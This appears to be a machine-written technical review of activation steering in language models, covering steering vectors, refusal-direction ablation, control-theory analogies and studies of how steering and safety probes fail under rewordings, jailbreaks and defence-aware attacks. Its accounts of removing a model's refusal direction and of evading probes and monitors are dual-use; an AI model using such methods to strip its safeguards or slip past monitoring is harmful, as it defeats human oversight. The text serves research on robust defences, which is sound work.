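# Can activation steering withstand adversarial and unfamiliar inputs?

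## Activation steering, and the difference between fixed and feedback control

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing its activations while it runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way from the input text to the next word. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay the same. Researchers use steering to make chat models refuse more or less often, to shift the style or sentiment of their writing, and to push them towards truthful answers. A few hundred example prompts are enough to find a usable edit, and applying it takes little more computation than an extra addition for each word.

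In its most common form, activation steering applies the same edit to every input, so an edit that works on the prompts its designer tried may fail on others. One possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a method was built on and the inputs it is used on. For example, an edit built from short multiple-choice questions may later have to work deep into a long conversation about tax. Another is a jailbreak, a prompt that someone deliberately writes to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can keep trying different prompts until one works. Control engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, holding a quantity steady despite outside influences, and their distinction between open-loop and closed-loop control applies quite well to steering.

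### How activations travel through a model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. If h is the vector for one token, each layer makes two additions to it, which Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write in roughly this form:

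h ← h + Attention(this token and the earlier ones)
h ← h + MLP(h)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention takes information from one token's vector and adds it to another's. In a model that generates text, this information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

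Both steps add to h rather than replace it, so at any layer h is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. h can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

This structure explains why a single edit can change a whole answer. A vector added to h at one layer stays in the sum, so every later layer receives it as part of its input, and attention carries its effects to later tokens. Later layers can cancel some or all of the edit, however. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some components mainly erase information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

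### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from two sets of prompts that differ in the trait of interest. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records h at one layer and one token position, averages the recordings within each set, and subtracts:

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

This is the difference in means. Averaging tends to cancel random variation within each set, leaving the difference between the two sets. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space.

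In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction for refusal. They computed the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each template token that follows the user's instruction. The difference between the two averages gave a candidate vector, whose length is meaningful as well as its direction because it is the distance between them. Using another 32 prompts of each kind, they then chose a vector that produced refusal when added, prevented refusal when removed, and otherwise changed the model little.

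Methods differ in how many examples they average. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition (ActAdd) as using a single pair of contrasting prompts and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) as using many. With one pair, every difference between the two prompts ends up in the vector, including unwanted ones. Using many pairs helps only if they don't all share the same unwanted difference. For example, if the answer showing the trait were always option A, the vector would partly encode the letter A. To avoid this, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises which letter that answer gets in its multiple-choice prompts.

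All these choices come before the test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for instance, fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before evaluating any test answers. This is good experimental practice because it prevents researchers from tuning the method to the test. It also means that the steering can't change in response to a particular test input.

### Adding a direction and removing one

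The simplest edit is addition:

h ← h + αv

The strength α sets how much of the vector to add, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Where the vector is added also matters. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but at every token, while *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* describes adding a vector at the last token only.

From here on, let v have length one, so that α alone carries the size of the push. The dot product v·h, the projection, then serves as a reading of how strongly the trait is present in h. The second basic edit takes that component out:

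h ← h − (v·h)v

Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation. They apply it at every layer and token so that no layer can add the direction back.

Suppose two prompts produce projections of 1 and 5. Adding 3v moves them to 4 and 8, so the gap between them stays the same, while removal sets both to 0. Addition takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) regard as a major limitation in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. The same α can therefore leave one prompt short of the target and push another well past it.

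They also object to zero as a target. A projection of zero means that the trait is absent only if trait-free inputs happen to sit at zero, and there is no particular reason why they should. Their alternative, affine concept editing, removes the component and then puts back a chosen amount. If trait-free examples average a projection of p₀ and trait-bearing ones average p₁, the edit sets the projection to

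p₀ + α(p₁ − p₀)

so that α = 0 gives the typical trait-free level and α = 1 the typical trait-bearing level, whatever the projection was beforehand.

### Open-loop and closed-loop control

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, distinguishes open-loop controllers, which do not use a measurement of what they control, from closed-loop, or feedback, controllers. A feedback controller measures the output, compares it with a target and acts on the difference.

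The chapter's example is a house with a thermostat. The target temperature is the setpoint. Heat leaking out through the walls is a disturbance, meaning something outside the controller that changes the quantity being controlled. The furnace is the actuator, the part that the controller uses to change the temperature. A timer that ran the furnace for six hours a day regardless of the temperature would be open-loop control, and it would leave the house cold in a hard winter.

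A furnace also has a maximum output, which Pearson notes must exceed the heat the house loses on the worst day. Otherwise the furnace saturates: it runs at full output, the room is still too cold, and a lower thermometer reading can't make it produce more heat. *Anti-windup PID controller* (Acquatella, 2026) quotes a course text that describes the feedback loop as broken at that point, with the system running as an open loop.

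In steering, the controlled quantity is the projection, the setpoint is a target projection, and the disturbance is mainly the input text. The actuator is the addition of αv, and it saturates when α reaches the designer's limit or when a larger α would damage the output.

### A worked example with one number

For example, a single projection, y, might have a setpoint of 4 and a value of 0 without steering. A hostile input shifts the projection by d = −3.

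An open-loop controller applies a fixed push of 4. An ordinary input ends exactly at the setpoint, but the hostile input ends at 4 − 3 = 1 because the controller corrects none of the disturbance. Raising the push to 7 would cancel this particular attack, but every ordinary input would then end at 7 instead of 4.

A feedback controller instead makes its push proportional to the error. With gain K, the push is K(4 − y), and the projection settles where

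y = K(4 − y) + d

Solving for y gives

y = 4K/(1 + K) + d/(1 + K)

With K = 9, the hostile input's projection ends at 3.3, compared with 3.6 without the disturbance. The attack lowered the projection by 3 units under the fixed push but lowers it by 0.3 under feedback control, because feedback divides the disturbance by 1 + K. The controller needs no information about what the disturbance is or where it came from. Lehigh University's *ME 343* (2009), a set of lecture slides, emphasizes this property.

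Feedback does worse than the fixed push on quiet inputs, reaching 3.6 where the fixed push reaches 4. A proportional controller pushes only while there is an error, so some error always remains after it settles. This is called steady-state error. In this example, feedback ends up closer to the setpoint than the fixed push only when a hostile shift is bigger than about 0.44. Pearson shows the same tradeoff with a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. On a 1% slope, the fixed throttle loses 5 mph and the feedback controller loses about 0.05 mph. On a level road, the fixed throttle holds exactly 65 mph and the feedback controller runs at about 64.4 mph.

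The same algebra covers one kind of distribution shift. If each unit of push has only half its usual effect on unfamiliar inputs, the fixed push of 4 ends at 2, half the target, while feedback falls only from 3.6 to about 3.3. University of Illinois' *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Control* gives the general formulas behind this example and shows that, for small changes, feedback also divides this kind of error by 1 + K.

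One obstacle to making K very large is saturation. To hold the projection at 3.3 on the hostile input, the controller needs a push of 6.3. If any push above 5 garbles the text and the designer caps it there, the projection ends at 2, and each further unit of hostile shift lowers it by one unit.

The other obstacle is instability. The equation above gives the value at which the controller settles, but it may never settle. Suppose a controller repeatedly measures the projection and sets its push to nine times the latest error. The hostile input starts at −3, an error of 7, so the controller pushes by 63 and the projection jumps to 60. The next push is −504, and the swings keep growing. A controller that moves its push only a twentieth of the way towards the computed value at each step halves the remaining gap each time and settles at 3.3. However, this takes several steps, and a model has a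 limited number of layers and tokens in which to make corrections.

### Which steering methods close a loop

Addition with a fixed α is open-loop by the textbook definition, since the push does not depend on any measurement of the current activation. Removal is harder to classify because its formula contains v·h, so the size of the edit depends on the current activation even though the vector is fixed. A prompt with a projection of 5 gets five times the correction of a prompt with a projection of 1. In effect, removal measures the projection and drives it to a setpoint of zero. Activation capping also depends on a measurement, since it changes h only when the projection leaves a permitted range.

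Researchers disagree about whether activation steering is open-loop or feedback control. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes contrastive addition as open-loop. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) classify activation steering as state feedback and reserve "open-loop" for prompting. Nguyen and colleagues claim that existing steering methods are proportional controllers. It is more useful to ask what a given method measures during the run and whether that measurement changes the next intervention.

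A feedback loop can run in two places in a transformer, and the choice matters. The first is across layers. The controller in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the projection at each layer with a setpoint for that layer and scales its correction by the difference. These corrections happen before the model picks its next token, so they can still affect that token.

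The second loop runs across generated tokens. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), the controller takes a reading at each new token and uses the error, together with a running average of past errors, to set the probability of adding a fixed push. This loop can respond to drift that builds up over a long answer, including drift caused by the model's own earlier words, but it cannot change tokens the model has already produced.

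Either way, the controller only holds a reading steady, and the model's behaviour can change while the reading doesn't. Pearson gives the example of a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire, which reads a comfortable temperature while someone in the study is cold. Pearson also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. A steering controller can fail in the same way. If an input changes what the model does without changing the projection onto v, the error stays at zero and the controller makes no correction.

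## Deciding what the steering must withstand and how to measure it

A controller can hold the activation it measures steady while the model's behaviour changes, so a test of steering has to score the model's answers as well as its activations. The tester also has to decide beforehand which inputs the steering should withstand. A vector that makes a tutoring app more encouraging may only need to keep working when questions are misspelt, but people will deliberately try to defeat one that keeps a public chatbot from helping with cyberattacks.

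### From typos to determined attackers

Typos and paraphrases are the mildest changes because they don't change the meaning. If steering still works, that shows the vector doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompts it came from. Random typos imitate careless users. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, make the test much harder by using software to search for small rewordings on which the steered model does badly, while keeping a minimum similarity to the original question. The similarity score is automatic, so someone should also check that the right answer to the question hasn't changed.

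A new task or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message) is a bigger change. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) makes vectors from plain prompts, then tests them on prompts with added text that explicitly asks for more or less of the target behaviour. Passing this test shows that steering still works when instructions encourage or discourage the behaviour, but only for instructions like those tested. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas, so vectors and detectors made from the default assistant may work less well when the model is playing a role.

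Long conversations test steering on longer inputs that include text the model wrote under steering. Passing this test shows that the steering effect lasts up to the length tested. If the topic changes as the conversation gets longer, a failure could come from the topic or the length, so it helps to include a version that pads the original question with irrelevant text.

None of these tests involves someone trying to make the model misbehave. Ready-made jailbreaks do, but their writers aimed them at other systems. Stopping them shows only that the defence handles those particular prompts, which its designer may have used for tuning. The most severe test is a defence-aware attacker, who knows how the defence works and adapts the attack to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against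 most of them. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Whether a defence passes this test also depends on how much effort the attackers make and whether they can see the model's activations, its output probabilities or only its text.

A system that passes a severe test can still fail a milder one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe missed 10% of short attacks and 2.4% when they were disguised with ready-made jailbreaks. But it missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code, and 43% when another language model rewrote the requests to hide their purpose. Kramár and colleagues call the rewriting test adaptive red teaming, but its final version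 rewrote each request only once, with no feedback from the probe, so it wasn't a fully defence-aware attack. The safest plan is to test every kind of change the system will meet.

### Four measurements for every question

Each test question needs four runs, with and without steering on both the original and the changed input. A convenient score for each run is the logit difference, which is the target answer's logit minus the opposite answer's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. If those are the only two answers, a logit difference of 0 gives the target answer a probability of 50%, +2 gives it about 88%, and −1 gives it about 27%. The steering gain is the steered logit difference minus the unsteered one on the same input.

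Here are two ways for the same vector to fail, with made-up numbers:

| Input | Unsteered | Steered | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Changed, push too weak | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| Changed, effect reversed | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

You need the unsteered scores to tell the two failures apart, because the steered model stops favoring the target answer in both. In the middle row, the vector shifts the score by the same amount as before, but the new input has moved the model further from the target. In the bottom row, the new input hasn't moved the model, but the vector now pushes it away from the target.

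Le and Le's two measures give opposite results for the middle row. They count an attack as successful when the steered model's probability for the target answer falls to 0.3 or below. A logit difference of −1 is a probability of 0.27, so this attack succeeds. They also call a vector robust on an input if its gain stays positive and doesn't shrink, and this vector meets both conditions. Both measures are useful because the first describes the answer the user gets and the second describes what the vector contributes.

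Their main results table omits one of the four measurements, the unsteered score on the attacked questions. On questions about conscientiousness, the largest model they tested gave the target answer an average probability of 0.94 without steering, 0.94 with one of the vectors, and 0.14 with that vector after the attack. Because steering had no visible effect before the attack, the fall to 0.14 may show only that the rewording changed the model's unsteered answer.

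Probabilities can also make a vector with a constant effect look weaker on some inputs. The same gain of 3 in logit difference raises the target's probability by 61 percentage points on the original input but by 25 points in the middle row. Tan and colleagues prefer logit differences partly because they probably vary more linearly with the activations. Averages hide problems too, since a mean gain of zero could come from a vector that does nothing or from one that adds 3 on half the questions and subtracts 3 on the rest.

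Tan and colleagues use two further checks that can help diagnose why steering fails. First, they measure the logit difference at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a line. The slope, which they call steerability, indicates whether stronger steering is likely to help, and a negative slope means the effect is reversed. Second, they make a new vector from the changed prompts and compare its slope with the original vector's on those prompts. If only the new vector works, the original doesn't generalise to them. If neither works, this way of steering may not suit the behaviour in that setting.

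### Which failures a stronger push can repair

A push that is too weak is the easiest failure to repair. The input in the middle row needs a gain of 6 to get back to +2, so doubling the strength would be enough if the effect is proportional. A fixed vector of that strength would then overshoot on the original input, taking it to +5. Feedback can avoid this by applying the larger push only to inputs that fall short.

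Saturation limits this repair. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), standard strengths failed to steer about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 nearly always moved the logit difference, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off topic, so a test that measured only logits would have missed these failures.

Steering more strongly makes a reversed effect worse. For example, doubling the strength in the bottom row would take the logit difference to about −2. Control engineers call the sign of a system's response its control direction. In *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025) explain that in a simple linear system, feedback with the wrong sign drives the state away from its target.

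In a language model, the outcome would depend on what the controller measures. If it measured the logit difference, the error would grow and the controller would increase the steering strength until it reached its limit. If it measured the projection onto v at the layer where it adds v, it would probably reach its setpoint and stop, because adding v always raises that projection, but the model's answer would still be wrong.

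Some adaptive controllers don't need to know the control direction in advance. Berger and colleagues describe one kind, based on work by Nussbaum in the 1980s, that can try both directions. A language model has few layers and tokens in which to run such trials, and the user would see the effects of some pushes in the wrong direction. Using a different vector for the affected inputs, or not steering them, seems more practical. It would help to know in advance which vectors are unreliable, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) investigates whether a vector's reliability depends on how cleanly the examples with and without the trait separate in activation space.

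The remaining failure occurs when the system misclassifies an input. Many steering systems use a detector or a projection to determine whether to steer and how strongly. If an input disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, the detector may never turn the steering on, even though the vector would have worked. Increasing the strength doesn't help in that case, because the steering is never applied.

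Feedback is especially exposed to misreadings. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists as one of its drawbacks that it feeds measurement noise into the system. In the earlier one-number example, the controller had a gain K of 9 and a setpoint of 4. Let y now be the true level of the trait, and suppose the input makes the reading too high by n. The controller then settles at

y = 4K/(1 + K) + d/(1 + K) − nK/(1 + K)

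As before, a hostile input that pushes the trait itself down by 3 lowers it by only 0.3 after the controller responds. One that makes the reading 3 too high lowers the trait by 2.7, leaving it at 0.9 while the controller reads 3.9. A fixed push would be unaffected by the misreading. The fractions 1/(1 + K) and K/(1 + K) always add up to one, so a higher K gives more protection from disturbances and less from misreadings. Integral action, in which the controller keeps increasing its push for as long as an error remains, doesn't solve this. It removes the measured error completely, so here it would settle with the reading at 4 and the trait at 1, and fixing that requires a better detector.

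To find misreadings, the tester should score the detector on the changed inputs and then, separately, force the steering on and measure the gain. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) comes close to this with a system that suppresses a model's knowledge of chosen texts. A gate assigns each query to a group of texts and picks the matching vectors. It still picked the right vectors when queries were paraphrased, and the results were the same as for the originals. When the researchers instead made the vectors from paraphrased texts, the steering worked but was weaker. The gate's success on paraphrases is unsurprising because it uses sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text trained to place paraphrases close together. That success is little evidence of how the gate would handle long prompts or deliberate disguises.

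### Checking what the steering should leave alone

Steering can hit its target and still damage something else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate efficacy, whether steering changes the intended property, from specificity, whether it changes only that property. They divide specificity into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. They check this with school-style maths problems and general-knowledge questions, among other tests.
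- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour survives. If the aim is to stop a model refusing harmless requests, it should still refuse harmful ones.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives on changed inputs, such as harmful requests with a jailbreak added.

For each part, the measure is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same test. Robust specificity is easy to confuse with efficacy on new inputs. For example, a vector could generalise well, reducing needless refusals on every new set of harmless questions, while also making jailbreaks more likely to work.

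When the aim is more refusal, refusing harmful requests becomes the target and answering harmless ones becomes the behaviour to protect. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so every safety score needs to be accompanied by a benign-utility score, the share of harmless requests that the model still answers usefully. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the method that lost the least safety under jailbreaks also cut one 8-billion-parameter model's compliance with a hard set of harmless requests from 43% to 22%.

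The harmless requests should go through the same changes as the harmful ones. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes caught every attack hidden in long prompts, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. It flagged under 2% of ordinary short ones, so testing benign utility only on short prompts would have missed most of the problem.

### Reading the percentages

Goyal and Daumé report a 35% to 55% drop in one model's robustness to jailbreaks after steering. These percentages are relative to the model's safety score before steering, which was 0.55. The score fell by 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the method. A reader who took "55%" as percentage points would conclude that the score had fallen to zero, when it had fallen to 0.25. Giving the scores before and after steering avoids this confusion.

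The choice of denominator can also make a success rate misleading. Le and Le attack only questions on which the steered model gives the target answer a probability above 0.3, but they divide the number of successful attacks by the total number of questions. If they attacked 60 out of 100 questions and succeeded on 54, they would report 54%, although 90% of the attacks worked. Steering that already fails on many ordinary questions leaves fewer to attack, so it can look more robust by this measure. Le and Le also report how often an attack reduces the gain by any amount. For that rate, 50% is a more sensible baseline than zero, because rewording that moved the gain up or down at random would reduce it about half the time.

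The measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In a published comparison they examine, one attack method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per request, while another scored 31% using a single response. They recommend defining beforehand what counts as success, which requests the test covers and what the attacker may do.

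The evaluation also needs a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed on each of two systems, and an automatic judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Steering could easily create a similar gap between a model and its steered version. If strong steering garbles an answer, a judge that only looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count that answer as compliance. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions on steered and unsteered answers separately.

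## Testing a fixed vector on new wording, prompts and tasks

In 2024, Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether a fixed vector keeps working when the prompt changes. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from a collection that a language model wrote to test other models for traits such as conscientiousness, political views or a wish to avoid being shut down. For each trait, they used Contrastive Activation Addition to make a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. Their main models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, are now small and old, but the results are a useful baseline because later researchers have kept using the same collection of questions.

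In their most troubling result, Tan and colleagues found that some vectors often backfired even when the prompts were unchanged. For several traits, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the test questions, even though these came from the same set as the questions used to build it. They call such inputs anti-steerable. For some traits, the effects formed two separate clusters, one of them in the unintended direction.

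The answer format explains part of this variation. Although the training questions used A and B equally often for the target answer, some vectors worked much better when the target was A and others when it was B. The words "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions for some traits but left most of it unexplained for others. Correcting a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't help, because the letter affects how much steering changes the answer.

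Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts by adding a sentence that encourages or discourages the trait. For the belief that nobody is watching, the encouraging sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They tested four shifts:

- from plain prompts to a user message that encourages the trait
- from plain prompts to a user message that discourages it
- from a system prompt that encourages the trait to a user message that discourages it
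- from a system prompt that discourages the trait to a user message that encourages it

Each vector came from the first kind of prompt and was tested on the second. Traits that were easy to steer before the shift mostly stayed easy to steer after it. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the shift was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the traits kept the same order.

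Those figures are encouraging, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect survives. It would still have been 1 if the new prompts had halved the effect of every vector. The average effect did fall, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt, although this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that survived). This is a drawback because people often want to use steering where the model would otherwise behave differently.

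### Why some vectors are unreliable

An averaged vector can describe a trait well only if the individual examples point in roughly the same direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 question sets of the same kind. Steering again pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% for the best trait to 50% for the worst.

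They found two properties of the training activations that predicted which traits would steer well. The first is directional agreement. Each training question gives a pair of activations, one with the answer that shows the trait and one with the answer that doesn't. The difference between them is an arrow in activation space, and the steering vector is the average of these arrows. When most arrows pointed in nearly the same direction as the average (high cosine similarity), steering had a larger effect and reversed less often.

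The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measure it with the discriminability index from signal detection theory:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections with and without the trait, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. For example, if the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off at zero would misclassify about 2% of the examples. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off would misclassify about 31%. The vector still points from one average to the other, but projecting a particular input onto it gives little information about whether that input has the trait.

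Steering remained unreliable even when the number of training examples rose from 5–30 to 200–500. Vectors for the same trait varied widely from sample to sample in the smaller range and were almost identical in the larger one, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format clearly steered better than the rest.

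*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of this work, concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for traits that the model represents non-linearly. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they show that steering tends to work badly when the arrows are scattered, and badly chosen questions could also scatter them. The practical use is clearer, because a designer can calculate both measures before steering and drop a trait that scores badly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the search for such warning signs to the shape of the two clouds of activations.

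### Searching for rewordings that defeat the vector

Tan and colleagues added instructions that openly encourage or discourage the trait. Le and Le instead searched for damaging rewordings of the question itself. Their June 2026 study is the broadest of its kind. It covers six personas from the same collection of questions: religion following, conscientiousness, self-improvement, alliance building, impact maximization and self-awareness. Each persona has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with 800 used to make the vector and 100 for the final test. The five models have between 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters.

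They compare four ways of finding what to add:

- Mean difference (MD) subtracts one average from the other, as above.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the training activations vary most.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses the direction that separates them.
- ODESteer learns a curved function that scores how desirable an activation is, then moves the activation uphill in ten small steps, so the push depends on the input.

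The three kinds of text change are synonym substitution, small spelling changes, and replacement words that a language model picks to fit the context.

Two rates based on the steering gain summarize the results. The directional-robustness rate is the share of questions with a positive gain after the rewording. The strength-reduction rate is the share with a smaller gain after the rewording than before.

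The denominator for both is what Le and Le call the steerable set. A question belongs to it if the steered model gives the target answer a probability above 0.3 on the original wording, even if steering didn't raise that probability. For example, a question would count as steerable if the unsteered model gave the target answer a probability of 0.9 and the vector lowered it to 0.8.

This table averages their results over the six personas and four methods, using the fuller figures in their appendix:

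| Model | Target probability, unsteered | Steered | Steered, reworded | Gain positive, original | Gain positive, reworded | Gain smaller after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 64% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 66% | 34% | 80% |
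| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 57% | 48% | 57% |

Le and Le conclude that steering is brittle in a structural way that doesn't depend on the method. They report that attacks succeed broadly, that steering weakens on nearly every steerable input, and that directional robustness falls by up to 64 percentage points. (The appendix has one slightly larger fall, of 65 points, for MD on the 14B model.)

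### How much of the damage is to the steering

The fall in probability from about 0.8 to about 0.2 is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the search stops as soon as the probability drops below 0.3, so the final values mostly reflect that threshold. Second, the main results omit the unsteered model's scores on the reworded questions. Le and Le must have those scores, since they need them to calculate the gain, and publishing them would show how much of the fall comes from the rewording itself.

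The strength-reduction rate separates the vector's effect from the model's own answer, but it counts every decrease equally, so a gain that falls from 3 to 2.9 counts the same as one that falls from 3 to zero. "Nearly every steerable input" describes only two of the five models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, whose rates of 85% and 80% are well above the 50% baseline for random changes. The other three models are between 47% and 59%, and individual combinations go as low as 19%.

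A bigger problem is that much of the steering hardly worked even on the original questions. On the smallest model, the average vector left the target probability unchanged and had a positive gain on only 44% of questions. Of the 120 combinations of model, method and persona, about 70 had a directional rate of 0.55 or less before any attack, so attacks on those combinations can't show much about how robust steering is.

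The rate can fall well below 0.5, which Le and Le treat as a floor that hides further damage. For impact maximization, PCA's rate on the 14B model fell from 0.58 to 0.08. In 24 combinations the rate was exactly 0.50 both before and after the attack, which suggests another explanation. A vector that pushes the model towards the word "Yes" whatever the question would have a positive gain on every question where "Yes" is the target answer and on none of the others. If half the questions had "Yes" as the target, the rate would be 0.50 on any wording. This would be the answer-word bias that Tan and colleagues found, and splitting the results by target answer would show whether it's the cause.

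The steering may also have been too weak. Le and Le use a strength of 1 for MD, PCA and ITI. Their PCA and ITI vectors have length one, while an MD vector is as long as the distance between the two averages. Tan and colleagues had warned that unit-length vectors can be on the wrong scale for a model and need their own strength setting. On four of the five models, the PCA vectors changed the average target probability by less than 0.02.

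The evidence still holds despite these problems for 14 of the 120 combinations. In these, the vector had a positive gain on at least 80% of the original questions, so there was a working effect to attack. The directional rate fell in all 14, from an average of 89% to 48%. Thirteen used Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-14B and one used Qwen3-4B, and together they covered MD, ITI and ODESteer.

When steering works, a determined search can usually find a rewording that makes it nearly as likely to push the model in the wrong direction as in the intended one. Ordinary typos and paraphrases presumably do less damage, because nobody chooses them for their effect on the vector.

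ODESteer did no better than the fixed vectors, even though it adjusts its steering to the input. Averaged over all models and personas, its gain was positive on 61% of the original questions and 44% of the reworded ones, compared with 63% and 48% for MD. Its gain also shrank slightly more often, on 70% of questions compared with 69% for MD. ODESteer learns its scoring function from the same fixed training questions, so a rewording can presumably move an activation to a region where the function steers it poorly.

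### Altered training text and the choice of layer

Le and Le also reword the training questions to see whether this changes which layer a designer would choose to steer. They use LayerNavigator, which automatically scores each layer by how well the two groups of activations separate and how consistently the training pairs point in the same direction. These criteria closely resemble the two measures that Braun and colleagues found useful.

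The abstract lists 17 layers as the largest shift in the chosen layer, but the detailed results include larger shifts. The chosen layer moved by 20 for three personas with PCA on the 30B model, and by 21 for conscientiousness with ITI on the 1.5B model. These figures are averages over the three kinds of text change, so at least one kind must have caused a shift at least that large. Shifts of this size are unusual, and the average was about 10 layers for PCA and 4 to 5 for each of the other methods.

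A user can't cause this failure by rewording a question, since the designer chooses the layer beforehand. The failure matters if the training text is messy or if an attacker can tamper with it. A large shift in the chosen layer could be harmless if two distant layers work almost equally well, so a more useful measure is the distance between LayerNavigator's choice and the layer Le and Le found best after trying them all. Rewording the training text increased that distance in most cases, but it was sometimes large already. On the 30B model with the original text, LayerNavigator's choice was 35 layers from the best one for PCA on religion following and 26 layers away for ODESteer on conscientiousness. This may be another reason why steering did so little on that model.

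Making the vectors from reworded text restored part of the effect lost on reworded test questions. MD and PCA improved most, mainly on the mid-sized and larger models. ITI improved less and ODESteer hardly at all. Performance on the original questions mostly did not drop, except with some PCA vectors at later layers of the larger models. But LayerNavigator often failed to pick the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a designer who relied on it would miss some of the benefit.

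The recovery suggests that the models still contain a usable direction for reworded questions and that the original vector misses part of it. It is weaker evidence that the new vectors would work as a defence, because it seems they were tested on an existing set of reworded questions, and an attacker could run the search again against the new vector.

### An honesty vector that transferred

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which first appeared in April 2026. They made one honesty vector and used it on tasks very unlike its training data.

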